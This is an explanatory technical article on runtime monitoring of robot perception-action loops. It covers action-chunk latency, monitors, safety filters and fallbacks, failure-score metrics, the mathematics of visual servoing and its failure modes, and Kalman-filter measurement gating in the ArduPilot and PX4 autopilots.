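# Runtime monitoring and constraint of the perception-action loop in robots and other embodied AI agents

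## The perception-action loop and three ways to supervise it

In the perception-action loop, a robot reads its sensors, estimates where things are, chooses a command, moves, and reads its sensors again. Robot arms, drones, self-driving cars and walking humanoids all repeat this loop many times a second. Runtime monitoring means watching the loop while the machine is working and raising an alarm when something looks wrong. Runtime constraint means limiting or replacing the machine's commands before they reach the motors. Engineers use both because tests before deployment cover only the situations that somebody thought of, and because errors in a physical machine affect how it moves.

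Engineers used to build the perception-action loop as a chain of modules for perception, planning and control, and could put a check between any two of them. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from a young nonprofit called the Physical AI Safety Institute, describes a shift to large learned models that take a plain instruction such as "tidy the kitchen" and produce the movements directly. Because a single network replaces the chain of modules, there are far fewer places to put a check.

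### One cycle at a kitchen counter

Someone might tell a robot arm with a camera on its wrist to pick up a mug. The mug stands beside a glass, and a person is working at the same counter.

The cycle begins with sensing, when the camera captures an image and the joint sensors measure angles. Glare can hide the rim of the glass, the gripper can block the view of the handle in the last few centimetres, and a knock can leave the camera slightly crooked. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) moved a simulated camera by 5 cm and 5 degrees, and a learned policy's failure rate on a set of tabletop tasks rose from 17% to 48%. They chose a disturbance large enough to degrade performance, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of an average knock.

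Estimation turns the readings into a description of the scene, such as the handle being 20 cm ahead and the glass 4 cm to the left of the mug. Older systems compute these numbers explicitly, often by sensor fusion, which combines several imperfect measurements into one estimate. In a learned policy, the estimate may exist only as a pattern of activity inside a network, so no log file gives the position of the glass. In both cases, the estimate can be wrong without any outward sign. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026), a review by the head of a company in this field, uses the term "silent failure" for cases where the software keeps running and the machine acts with high apparent confidence on a false estimate of the world.

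The policy, the rule that turns observations into commands, makes the decision. It can choose the wrong object, or the right object but a path that would hit the glass.

A motor command then has to become force. Nearly all learned policies for arms output a position (Zhang and Deng, *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, 2026), which a stack of fixed controllers, the servo stack, converts into torque. The further the arm is from its target, the harder the servo pushes. If the glass is in the way, the push grows until the glass gives way or a limit trips, because the servo can't distinguish intended contact from an obstacle. The motion can also be the wrong size. In simulations by Jadhav and colleagues, scaling every action down to 70% raised the failure rate from 17% to 28%.

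Finally the arm moves, and the error causes the mug to slip or the side of the gripper to push the glass toward the edge of the counter. The next image shows the changed scene from a new position, and the cycle starts again. Visual servoing, the older practice of steering a robot by the error in its image, relies on this feedback to correct small mistakes.

### Half a second on one image

Suppose the policy on this arm is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot motions. Developers often start from a vision-language model, which already relates pictures to text, and train it further on recordings of people steering robots by remote control. In one popular method, they reassign the least-used entries in the model's vocabulary to represent movements. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled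 Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, among other examples. The π series, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a separate network for continuous motion.

Models of this size are slow for an arm, whose controllers commonly need a new target every 20 milliseconds or sooner. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites 321 milliseconds as the best latency of an OpenVLA variant that its developers had optimised for speed. Newer models can be quicker, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 80 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card.

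The usual remedy is the action chunk, a short sequence of commands that the policy issues at once and the robot carries out before the next call. Black and colleagues write H for the number of actions in a chunk and s for the number the robot executes before switching to a new chunk. The arm reacts slowly if s is large, but a small s makes its motion jerky, because one chunk may take the arm left of the glass and the next may take it right.

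Different parts of a single arm's perception-action loop run at different rates. The wrist camera in *FreeSpeed* (2026) delivers 60 images a second to a robot that executes commands at 30 Hz. The Franka arm, a common research robot, accepts commands and returns joint measurements and collision signals at 1,000 Hz, according to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*. The learned policy in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) runs at about 10 Hz on a Franka with a wrist camera. The gap between command and policy rates is much wider in *UniLAP* (2026), where the arm receives joint targets at 200 Hz but a new action chunk only about every 3.5 seconds.

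Suppose the arm in the mug example runs at the rates that Jadhav and colleagues used in simulation, with a 20 Hz controller and one policy call every 10 steps. The arm then follows commands computed from a single observation for 10/20 = 0.5 s. If the person reaches for the glass just after the camera takes its picture, a hand moving at 0.3 m/s covers 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 m before the policy receives another image, which is nearly four times the gap between the mug and the glass.

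Computing time adds to the image's age. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) cites an estimate of 273 milliseconds for one π model on a remote server behind a slow connection. With that delay, the image would be about 0.77 s old by the end of the chunk, and the hand would have moved 23 cm. An arm that pauses while the network computes starts each chunk from the pose in the image, but the person's hand keeps moving during the pause.

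Agouzoul also measured how stale images affect performance on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Without any countermeasure, a small VLA's success rate fell from about 61% with no delay to 10–12% with a delay of 20 control steps. Objects in LIBERO do not move on their own (*LIBERO-RIG*, 2026), so the arm's own movement was enough to cause this drop. At a real counter, the person moves too.

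Between policy calls, only the servo stack responds to a disturbance, and it does so by holding to the commanded positions. A supervisor that runs once per policy call has the same half-second gap. One that runs at the joint controller's rate can react within milliseconds, but joint angles and forces reveal the glass only once the arm has touched it. A supervisor that runs at the camera's rate falls between the two. At 60 images a second, it can use about thirty during each half-second chunk, while the policy uses none of them until its next call.

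### Monitor, filter, fallback

Suppose the policy now commands the gripper to move toward the mug at 10 cm/s while moving sideways toward the glass at 4 cm/s. The gripper is already as close to the glass as the operator allows.

A runtime monitor may compute a score and raise an alarm, but it does not change this command. If nothing responds to the alarm, the arm moves exactly as it would have without the monitor, and the glass tips over.

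A safety filter changes the policy's command as little as possible. If the command satisfies the stated constraint, the filter sends it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends the nearest command that does. With the constraint "come no closer to the glass", the nearest permitted command is 10 cm/s toward the mug and zero sideways, so the arm can still reach the mug.

A fallback controller replaces the policy's command with its own, for instance to stop the arm or back it out along the path it took. Engineers choose it because it is simpler and better understood than the policy, but it usually won't complete the task, such as fetching a mug.

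Real systems combine these parts. The architecture that Kim and colleagues propose has a monitoring layer that rates the risk in perception, planning and control, and an intervention layer that rejects bad plans and corrects unsafe motor commands. They want both a filter that enforces physical limits and a component that reasons about meaning, because the filter cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous in context, and the reasoning component is too slow to prevent a collision.

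Any of these supervisors can fail through bad input. Barak Or works through the case of a warehouse robot that drives at 1.2 m/s, needs 0.25 s to react and brakes at 1.6 m/s². Its stopping distance is the distance covered while reacting, plus the braking distance, plus a margin of 0.2 m:

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m

If the robot can rely on only 0.8 m of clear floor, a supervisor should refuse the command. But if an out-of-date map shows an empty aisle where there is now a pallet, the supervisor can apply the same formula correctly and still approve the command, and the robot will hit the pallet.

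### Task failure and harm

In one run, the gripper closes on the mug at a bad angle and cannot lift it. Because the grip force is capped, the fingers stall until time runs out, and the task fails without breaking anything. The unattended robot stations in *ENPIRE* (2026) rely on a torque limit on the gripper to make a bad contact end in "a safe stall". In another run, the arm lifts the mug on the first try but swings it past the person's face, two centimetres away, and most evaluations would record a success.

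In simulation, robots often complete a task while breaking a safety limit. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked runs of existing benchmark tasks against physical limits, including 200 newtons of contact force and 5 mm of movement for objects the robot was not supposed to touch. Fifteen tabletop policies each succeeded in more than 90% of their runs but broke at least one limit in 18–28% of runs. In the kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful runs broke at least one. GR00T-N1.7 beat the older OpenVLA by 24.8 points on success but stayed within the limits less often (72.0% of runs against 77.4%), so ranking models by success alone can be misleading. The simulated scenes contain no people and some of the limits are strict, so the rate of injury in a real kitchen could be very different from these violation rates.

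*Intervention-Robust VLA*, a 2026 paper on robots with safety filters, aims for a high probability that a run is both successful and safe throughout. A monitor trained on records of success and failure may miss the swing past the face, because no example in those records marks it as bad. A filter that enforces a minimum distance from people would catch the swing but not the stalled gripper.

### Policies that change after deployment

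Engineers set up a monitor for the policy they have at the time. A policy is non-static if its behaviour changes afterwards, and the term covers three situations.

The developer may install new weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Jadhav and colleagues mention two systems, π*0.6 and Learning While Deploying, whose developers improve the policy by reinforcement learning (training by reward) on data from deployed robots. After an update, an arm that used to approach the mug from the right may approach it from the left, over the glass.

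A policy may instead learn during use. Zhang and Deng describe methods that store recent experience in an internal state, in temporary weights, or in the network's input context. Because this learning happens without a new release, engineers have no release date on which to recheck the monitor.

A robot's job can also change while its weights stay the same. A VLA takes its instruction as an input, so a new instruction such as "pick up the glass" turns the same network into a different controller. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes a set-up in which a new instruction can shape the next action chunk without retraining or reloading, so a record of software versions would not show the change.

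The three can coincide. In the real-robot recordings that Jadhav and colleagues studied, for example, each task had its own fine-tuned weights, so changing the task also changed the network.

### Ranking runs and counting false alarms

Many monitors reduce their evidence to a failure score, a number that should be higher when a run is going to fail, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The table shows the highest score reached in each of seven invented runs of the mug task, four successes and three failures. It then repeats the runs under two later conditions, with the threshold kept at 0.45.

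| Condition | Scores of successful runs | Scores of failed runs | AUROC | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At set-up | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.92 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Every score higher by 0.3 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.92 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Scores mixed up | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank failed runs above successful ones. Pairing every failed run with every successful one gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the failed run has the higher score. At set-up, this is true of every pair except the failed run at 0.4 and the successful run at 0.5, so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

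The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that set off the alarm, here one in four. It depends on the threshold, which engineers often derive from the scores of past runs (a conformal threshold is one example). AUROC does not depend on the threshold. If every score rises by 0.3, perhaps because the light has changed, the false-alarm rate rises to three in four, and moving the threshold to 0.75 restores the original performance exactly. No threshold can do this for the mixed-up scores, because any setting that allows only one false alarm in four catches at most one of the three failures.

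Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If a robot arm succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate will raise nine false alarms. If it also catches six of the ten failures, nine of its 15 alarms are false.

A high AUROC can also be misleading. Failed runs in simulation tend to last until the time limit, so a detector can score well just by measuring elapsed time. On one set of LIBERO tasks, Jadhav and colleagues found that elapsed time alone would flag every failure at a false-alarm rate of about 10%. When they compared scores only up to the length of the shortest successful run, elapsed time had an AUROC of 0.500.

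## Visual servoing and the checks it makes possible

Visual servoing computes its error by comparing the camera's current image with the image it should record at the goal. *Visual Servoing*, a handbook chapter by Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke (2016), lists grasping, aircraft landing and satellite docking among the method's uses. The robot chooses its command using a formula for how the image changes when the camera moves. The formula also predicts how the next image should change, so every frame tests the formula.

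For the mug task, the software might track four points on the mug, such as the corners of a printed label. The vector s lists their current image coordinates, and s* lists the coordinates they should have when the gripper is in place. The error is

e = s − s*

Engineers often obtain s* by moving the arm to the goal once and recording the image. The final position then does not depend on the camera's calibration, because the arm is in the right place when the current image matches the recorded one.

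### How an image point moves when the camera moves

Place the origin at the camera, with the Z axis pointing forward along the line of sight. A point at (X, Y, Z) appears in the image at x = X/Z and y = Y/Z, once the software has converted pixels with the camera's focal length and image centre. Differentiating gives

ẋ = (Ẋ − xŻ)/Z and ẏ = (Ẏ − yŻ)/Z

The mug stands still while the camera travels at (v_x, v_y, v_z) and turns at (ω_x, ω_y, ω_z). Relative to the camera, the point therefore moves the opposite way:

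Ẋ = −v_x − ω_y Z + ω_z Y

Ẏ = −v_y − ω_z X + ω_x Z

Ż = −v_z − ω_x Y + ω_y X

Substituting these into the first pair of equations leaves ẋ and ẏ as weighted sums of the six camera velocities. The weights form the interaction matrix L, which for one point has two rows:

| | v_x | v_y | v_z | ω_x | ω_y | ω_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ẋ | −1/Z | 0 | x/Z | xy | −(1 + x²) | y |
| ẏ | 0 | −1/Z | y/Z | 1 + y² | −xy | −x |

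The depth Z appears only in the three columns for travel. When the camera turns, near and far points shift by the same amount, but when it slides sideways, near points shift more. The software cannot measure Z from a single image, so it has to estimate it, and a bad estimate introduces errors into the travel columns.

### The control law

For several points, the designer stacks their rows into one tall matrix. With v now standing for all six velocities and s* fixed, ė = Lv. The designer wants the error to shrink at a rate proportional to its size, ė = −λe, where λ is the gain. Solving for the velocity gives the control law

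v = −λL̂⁺e

The hat marks the software's estimate of the matrix. The plus sign marks the pseudo-inverse, which picks the velocity whose expected image motion comes closest to the wanted one. Putting this command back into ė = Lv gives what the error really does:

ė = −λLL̂⁺e

Here L describes the real camera and scene, and L̂ describes them as modeled in the software. If LL̂⁺ is the identity matrix, every component of the error decays exponentially.

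Each point contributes two rows and the camera has six velocity components, so three points are the minimum. But three points look the same from four different camera poses, so most designers use at least four points.

This version, in which s holds image coordinates, is called image-based servoing. In pose-based servoing, s holds the camera's position and orientation relative to the object, which the software first computes, usually from a 3D model. The camera can follow a straight line through space, but nothing controls where the features fall in the image. A small pixel error can also become a large pose error. Chaumette and colleagues show two clearly different camera poses from which four points on a plane look almost identical.

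Image-based servoing tolerates depth errors better, because they change the path but not the place where e = 0. *Determination of All Stable and Unstable Equilibria for Image-Point-Based Visual Servoing* (Colotti, García Fontán and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which a camera about 2.5 m from its target still settled exactly at the goal despite random errors of up to 5 cm in every depth. Adding image noise of up to 5 pixels shifted its average resting position by only about 3 mm.

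### A wrong depth in one frame

The simplest case has one point and one direction of motion. The wrist camera can only slide sideways, so ẋ = −v_x/Z and the control law reduces to v_x = λẐe, where Ẑ is the assumed depth. If the camera holds this speed for one frame of length Δt, then

next error = (1 − λΔt × Ẑ/Z) × current error

If λΔt = 0.8 and the depth estimate is correct, the error is multiplied by 0.2 in each frame. If the software overestimates the depth threefold, the factor becomes 1 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.4, so the error changes sign and grows in each frame.

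Suppose the camera is 20 cm from the mug and starts 2 cm to the right of where it should be. The table shows how the camera's offset changes when the software assumes the correct distance of 20 cm and when it assumes 60 cm.

| Command | Assumed depth 20 cm | Assumed depth 60 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 cm right | 2.0 cm right |
| After 1 | 0.4 cm right | 2.8 cm left |
| After 2 | 0.08 cm right | 3.9 cm right |
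| After 3 | 0.02 cm right | 5.5 cm left |

The third swing carries the gripper more than 4 cm to the left, where the glass stands. The problem is already detectable in the first frame. The error in image coordinates is −0.10, so the software expects the point to shift by 0.08, but it shifts by 0.24, three times as far.

A lower gain would have hidden the mistake. With λΔt = 0.1, a threefold overestimate multiplies the error by 0.7 per frame, and the arm reaches the goal faster than its designer intended. The measured shift would still be three times the expected one, so comparing the two can expose a wrong model even when the run looks successful.

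### The image-motion residual

For any number of points, the comparison takes one subtraction per frame:

residual = Δs − L̂vΔt

Δs is the measured change in the features and L̂vΔt is the expected one. For the first command above, the residual is 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16. A runtime monitor would raise an alarm when the residual is larger than noise alone could produce.

Noise limits this test. If each image coordinate can be wrong by 0.003, about 2 pixels on the camera that Colotti and colleagues simulated, the difference between two frames can be wrong by 0.006. At the same gain of 0.8, a 20% depth error produces a residual of 0.016 when the camera is 2 cm from the goal, which is large enough to detect. Once the camera is within 7.5 mm of the goal, the commands are so small that the residual from the same error can't be distinguished from noise.

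Chaumette and colleagues describe two established uses of this subtraction, neither of which is to raise an alarm. In one, the software treats the residual as evidence that L̂ is wrong and corrects the matrix slightly after every frame. In the other, it assumes that L̂ is right and attributes the residual to the target's motion.

Suppose the depth in the mug example is correct, the camera takes ten images a second, and someone slides the mug 3.2 cm to the right during the first frame. The camera's own motion shifts the point by 0.08 and the mug's motion adds 0.16, so the residual is again 0.16. A calibration fault that set the focal length to a third of its true value would produce the same residual, because the software would also measure three times the motion it predicted. An alarm on the residual shows that the formula and the image disagree but doesn't identify the cause.

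The next frame can help narrow down the cause of the residual. If the depth is wrong, the camera has overshot and moves back, so the residual changes sign, to −0.22. If the mug keeps sliding at the same speed, the residual stays at 0.16. Stopping the arm distinguishes the two cases more clearly, because a depth or focal-length error produces no residual when the camera is still, but a moving mug does.

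The distinction matters for the response because a better depth estimate does not help the arm catch a moving mug. In the continuous one-axis model, a target that shifts the image at a constant rate b leaves a permanent error of b/λ. Here b is 1.6 per second and λ is 8 per second, so the camera would trail the mug by 0.2 in image coordinates, or 4 cm. Chaumette and colleagues note that adding a term that sums past errors removes this lag, but only if the target's velocity is constant.

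### Retreat and the half-turn

The residual tests whether the formula is accurate, but an accurate formula can still produce a bad path. The best-known example is a camera that has to rotate about its own line of sight, perhaps because the mug's label is upside down in the image.

A pure rotation by an angle α would move each image point along an arc around the centre. The control law instead moves the points along straight lines, since it is meant to shrink the error in every coordinate at the same rate. Halfway along its line, a point that began at distance r from the centre is only r × cos(α/2) from it. The camera can bring the points that close to the centre only by backing off until the mug looks smaller, so its greatest depth is the goal depth divided by cos(α/2).

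For a 90° rotation, the camera backs off to 1.4 times the goal depth, which most arms can manage. At 160° the factor is 5.8, so a camera that should finish 20 cm from the mug first withdraws to 1.15 m. *An Asymptotically Stable Switched System Visual Controller for Eye in Hand Robots* (Gans and Hutchinson, 2003) reports a simulated 160° rotation in which the camera retreated almost three metres, beyond the reach of many arms. At exactly 180°, the lines pass through the centre of the image, so the control law commands no rotation and the camera would back away forever.

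A monitor that checked only the image would miss the camera's retreat, because the features stay in view and move as the formula predicts. But the arm's joint sensors show how far the camera has travelled, so a limit on that distance would catch the retreat early.

The fault depends on how L̂ is chosen. Some designers compute L̂ once, for the goal pose, and keep it constant so they don't have to estimate depth in every frame. Under a large rotation, the camera then drifts forward instead of backward, which at a kitchen counter means toward the mug. Averaging the current matrix with the goal matrix cancels the drift for every angle except a half-turn. Describing each point by its angle and its distance from the image centre also yields a pure rotation in Chaumette and colleagues' example.

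### Local minima

Four points give eight errors, which the control law turns into six velocities, so some combinations of errors produce a command of zero. If the arm reaches a pose where this happens and small disturbances do not dislodge it, the arm has settled in a local minimum with the gripper in the wrong place.

A monitor can recognise this state because the command is near zero while the error is not. The residual does not reveal it, because the predicted and observed motion are both zero.

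For decades, engineers found false resting poses, where the controller commands no motion although the camera is not at the goal, only by chance or by guessing where they might lie. Colotti and colleagues rewrote the zero-command condition as a system of polynomial equations and solved for every resting pose in a set of test cases. With an exact interaction matrix, both cases with four non-coplanar points had one false resting pose. Four coplanar points also had one when the camera viewed their plane at a slant from the goal, but they found none when the camera faced the plane squarely at the goal.

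Colotti and colleagues also found saddles, which are unstable poses where a tiny push sends the camera one way or the other. In the three cases with a false resting pose, about half of the simulated runs that began within 1 cm and 0.5° of a saddle ended in the wrong place. When a real arm started repeatedly from the same pose near a saddle, it sometimes reached the goal and sometimes the false resting pose. Colotti and colleagues deliberately chose the hardest starting points, so the results don't show how often an ordinary run goes wrong.

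In some cases, the image at the false pose closely resembled the goal image. A monitor that accepts any small error as success could then wrongly report that the gripper is in place. Engineers could look for such poses before a run but not during one, because one case took almost 35 hours on a 12-core server. The solver also could not handle more than four points with the exact matrix.

The constant goal matrix did better on this count, since the goal was the only stable resting pose in every case that Colotti and colleagues tested with it. The paths were erratic, though. Some simulated runs failed because the camera came so close to a point that the point's depth fell to zero, which on a real counter would probably mean a collision.

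### Singularities and lost features

A singularity is a camera pose at which some movement of the camera leaves the image momentarily unchanged. The matrix L then loses rank, so its rows no longer determine all six velocities. Near such a pose, L keeps full rank but one camera movement barely changes the image, so the control law commands a very large velocity to correct a tiny error.

The condition number of L measures how close the camera is to a singularity. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest image change that camera movements of unit size can produce, and it grows without limit as the camera approaches one. The software already computes L̂ in every frame, so checking its condition number adds little work.

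*Singularity Analysis for the Perspective-Four and Five-Line Problems* (García Fontán, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) shows why the condition number is worth monitoring. In its simulation, a camera steered by four straight edges, with a perfectly known interaction matrix and no noise, and a singularity lay between its start and its goal. As the camera approached the singularity, the inverse of the condition number fell almost to zero and the velocity commands rose to about a hundred times those of a normal run. The camera moved away from its goal for a while, but the size of the image error stayed roughly constant, so a monitor that tracked only the error would have registered little change.

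A camera can receive very high velocity commands without crossing the singularity. This happened to another simulated camera, which started further from the singularity and nearer to the goal. A threshold on the condition number therefore needs some margin.

Tracking more features reduces the risk of a singularity. With three points, every camera position on a certain cylinder through them is singular. García Fontán and colleagues cite a 2021 result that four points leave only two to six singular camera positions. For straight edges, they derive up to ten unavoidable singular positions with four lines and, in general, none with five. Special arrangements of five lines can still have some.

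All of this assumes that the camera can see the features, but they may move out of the image or the gripper may cover them. A monitor can count them in each frame and stop the arm before the count falls below three. The count does not reveal a mismatch, in which the software pairs a point on the mug with the wrong point in the goal image. If two labels swap mid-run, the residual jumps. If the pairing was wrong from the first frame, the residual can stay small, because each point's expected motion depends on its current position, not its goal position.

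### What the stability proofs cover

Engineers usually prove stability by finding a quantity that must keep falling until the robot reaches its goal. For visual servoing, the natural choice is half the squared length of the error e. It always falls if LL̂⁺ is positive definite, because the actual image motion then has a component that reduces the error.

With four points, LL̂⁺ is an 8 × 8 matrix of rank 6 at most, so it can never meet this condition. A weaker condition on the 6 × 6 product L̂⁺L holds if the estimates are not too coarse, and it ensures local stability, meaning that the camera reaches the goal if it starts close enough. Nobody has a general formula for how close that is. Chaumette and colleagues call the region "surprisingly quite large in practice", but that description is not a bound an engineer could use in a safety case.

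Having a single resting pose does not guarantee that the camera will reach the goal either. Colotti and colleagues found that when the goal view shows a square centred and parallel to the image, the goal is the only resting pose. Yet a camera that starts a half-turn away backs up indefinitely and never reaches it.

Pose-based servoing has a stability proof that holds from almost any starting pose, but only if the pose estimate is perfect. None of these proofs guarantees that the features stay in the camera's view.

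These proofs also assume that time is continuous and that the robot carries out each velocity exactly. In the one-axis example, LL̂⁺ is Ẑ/Z, which is 3 when the software overestimates the depth threefold. Because 3 is positive, the continuous-time condition holds, but the sampled loop still diverges, so the frame-by-frame check is needed even with such a proof.

### Combining image and pose

The two versions fail in different ways, so several researchers have combined them. In 2½-D servoing, the software estimates the remaining rotation by comparing the current image with the goal image, and controls that rotation directly. It controls translation using the image position of one reference point and the ratio of that point's current depth to its depth at the goal. Because rotation is controlled separately, a large turn no longer makes the camera back away. *2 1/2 D visual servoing* presents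 the scheme as a remedy for the local minima and singularities of the image-based version.

Malis and Chaumette (2002), in *Theoretical improvements in the stability analysis*, analysed how much calibration error such schemes can tolerate. For the original 2½-D scheme with a simple proportional law, they proved local stability. For a variant that multiplies the image coordinates by the depth ratio, they found a necessary and sufficient condition on the errors in the camera's parameters and mounting for convergence from any starting point, and large errors can satisfy it. When they simulated errors that violated the condition, 50% in the focal length and image centre together with 100° in the camera's orientation, the servoing error oscillated and grew.

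The variant's convergence in theory does not guarantee that the object stays in view. Malis and Chaumette tested it on a real arm with several deliberate calibration errors, including an assumed distance of 60 cm where the true distance was 40 cm. With constant gains, the object drifted to the edge of the image, and they stopped the run after about a second. They then added a rule that reduces the rotation gain as the travel error grows and sets it to zero if that error exceeds its starting value. With this rule, the arm converged until every point on the object's outline was within half a pixel of its target. Other designers explicitly constrain the commands to keep the object in view, as in a safety filter.

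Gans and Hutchinson instead switch between complete controllers. The software monitors the outermost feature's distance from the image centre during pose-based control, and the camera's distance from the object during image-based control. When the monitored distance reaches its limit, the other controller takes over and reduces it. In their simulated 160° rotation, the pose-based controller alone lost the features from view. The switched system started with image-based control, changed to pose-based control when the camera had retreated too far, and reached the goal.

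Switching needs its own proof because alternating badly between two stable controllers can make the whole system unstable. Gans and Hutchinson prove that their switching system converges after a finite number of switches, assuming that the features do not move, no local minimum exists and the goal lies within both limits. A person who slides the mug along the counter breaks the first assumption. Neither of the two distances that trigger a switch would necessarily reveal the movement, but the image-motion residual could.

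## Sensor fusion and the test of surprising measurements

A monitor that checks the image-motion residual needs an estimate of how large noise alone could make that residual. The servoing formula does not provide one, but a sensor-fusion filter does, because it keeps a running estimate of its own error. Engineers use these filters to combine sensors with different weaknesses. A GPS receiver is noisy, but its errors usually don't build up over time. An inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, responds within milliseconds, but its errors accumulate. Fusing the two gives a better position estimate than either alone, and the filter can use the same calculations to test each measurement before it changes the estimate.

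### Predict and correct

The standard fusion method, the Kalman filter, alternates between predicting and correcting. In the simplest case it tracks one number, such as the north–south position of a hovering drone. It stores an estimate x̂ and a variance P, the expected squared error of that estimate.

ArduPilot's guide *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* describes how an early filter in the open-source autopilot uses the IMU to make its prediction. The filter adds up the gyroscope readings to get the drone's orientation, uses the orientation to turn the accelerometer readings into accelerations north, east and down, and removes gravity. It then adds up the accelerations to get velocity, and the velocities to get position. Each prediction introduces some error, so the filter also raises P by an amount Q.

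The correction happens when another sensor, such as the GPS receiver, delivers a measurement z whose noise has variance R. The filter computes three quantities:

ν = z − x̂

S = P + R

K = P/S

The innovation ν is the difference between the measurement and the prediction. Its variance S is the sum of the estimate's variance P and the sensor's noise variance, because both the estimate and the sensor can be wrong. The gain K is the share of S that comes from the estimate. The filter moves the estimate to x̂ + Kν and lowers its variance from P to (1 − K)P.

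Suppose the drone's predicted position has a variance of 0.25 m² and GPS readings have a variance of 1 m². Then S = 1.25 m² and K = 0.2, so a GPS reading 1 m north of the prediction moves the estimate 20 cm north. The estimate's variance falls to 0.2 m². If the next prediction adds 0.05 m², P returns to 0.25 m² and the next update has the same gain.

A real autopilot estimates many quantities at once. The main filter in PX4, another open-source autopilot, estimates 24, including velocity, orientation, sensor biases and wind. P then becomes a matrix that also describes which errors tend to occur together, and a matrix H converts the estimated state into a predicted measurement. The formulas become ν = z − Hx̂, S = HPHᵀ + R and K = PHᵀS⁻¹. Because P includes the relationships between errors, a GPS position measurement can also correct the estimates of velocity, orientation and gyroscope bias.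 Both autopilots use an extended Kalman filter, which replaces curved relationships with straight-line approximations around the current estimate.

### Why the test statistic is chi-square

If the filter's model is right, its innovations have mean zero and variance S. Yoon, Wan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Resilient UAV* that if the model is also linear with Gaussian noise, the innovations are Gaussian, because any weighted sum of Gaussian variables is Gaussian. Dividing an innovation ν by √S then gives a standard normal variable. Its square, ν²/S, follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is defined as the distribution of a squared standard normal variable.

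For several measurements at once, the statistic is

νᵀS⁻¹ν

If S = AAᵀ and w = A⁻¹ν, the entries of w are independent standard normal variables, and the statistic equals wᵀw, the sum of their squares. With m measurements, it therefore follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom and has a mean of m. Noise alone pushes it above 6.6 in 1% of updates when m = 1, and above 9.2 when m = 2.

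The matrix S⁻¹ matters when errors are correlated. Suppose a drone is flying north-east and the filter's estimate of the distance travelled is uncertain, so that the north and east innovations each have a variance of 1.25 m² and a covariance of 1 m². An innovation of 1.5 m north and 1.5 m east gives a statistic of 2, which is unremarkable. An innovation of 1.5 m north and 1.5 m west gives 18. Separate tests of each direction would accept both innovations, because 1.5 m is only 1.3 standard deviations in either direction.

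A gate is the limit beyond which the filter rejects a measurement. In the one-dimensional example, a gate of five standard deviations lies at 5 × √1.25 = 5.6 m. If the GPS position jumps by 8 m, ν²/S is 51.2, which exceeds the limit of 5² = 25, so the filter discards the reading and the estimate stays where it was. Without the gate, the first bad reading would shift the estimate by 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 m, and the position controller would start flying the drone the other way to compensate.

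Yoon and colleagues simulated what happens without a test. They added a false offset of 100 to both coordinates of a drone's GPS position. The estimated position settled at the target, (10, 10), while the drone headed for (−90, −90).

### Gates and test ratios in two autopilots

Both autopilots let the operator set a gate for each type of measurement, in standard deviations. ArduPilot's early guide uses 3 as an example, and a reference page for PX4's firmware lists a default of 5 for barometer and GPS height. With Gaussian noise, a gate of 3 rejects one good measurement in 370, or one every 74 seconds at five measurements a second. A gate of 5 rejects one in 1.7 million, or about one every four days. The wider gate also lets larger errors through.

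The autopilots log a test ratio, the size of the innovation divided by the gate. The 8 m jump has a ratio of 8/5.6 = 1.4. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* describes the filter before the current default, which uses measurements with a ratio below 1 and rejects those with a ratio above 1. With good sensors, the ratios typically stay below 0.3 in flight. PX4's guidance is that they should stay below 0.5 apart from occasional spikes.

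Comparing the ratios of different sensors can help locate a fault, which the single residual in visual servoing could not do. According to PX4's guide, a wrong heading makes the velocity ratio climb quickly once the vehicle starts to move, but barely affects height. Strong vibration disturbs both vertical and horizontal measurements but has little effect on the magnetometer, the electronic compass. When GPS accuracy drops, the innovations usually grow along with the receiver's reported error.

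### Several filters and a selector

A gate offers little protection against a bad IMU. The filter uses IMU data to make its predictions, so a fault there can make the innovations of all the other sensors large, and the filter may then reject good measurements from them.

PX4 can run several complete filters in parallel, one for each combination of IMU and magnetometer, so two of each make four filters. A selector compares how consistent each filter is with its own sensors and uses the best one, which can help detect an IMU whose readings have stuck or suddenly shifted. With three or more IMUs, the selector can also compare each with the median and isolate a large gyroscope error sooner. The design allows up to 16 filters, but processing power limits the number in practice. PX4's developers report an acceptable load with four on one type of flight processor.

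By default, PX4 runs only one filter and chooses among the sensors before their data reach it. This protects the drone if a sensor stops sending data, but not if it keeps sending wrong data.

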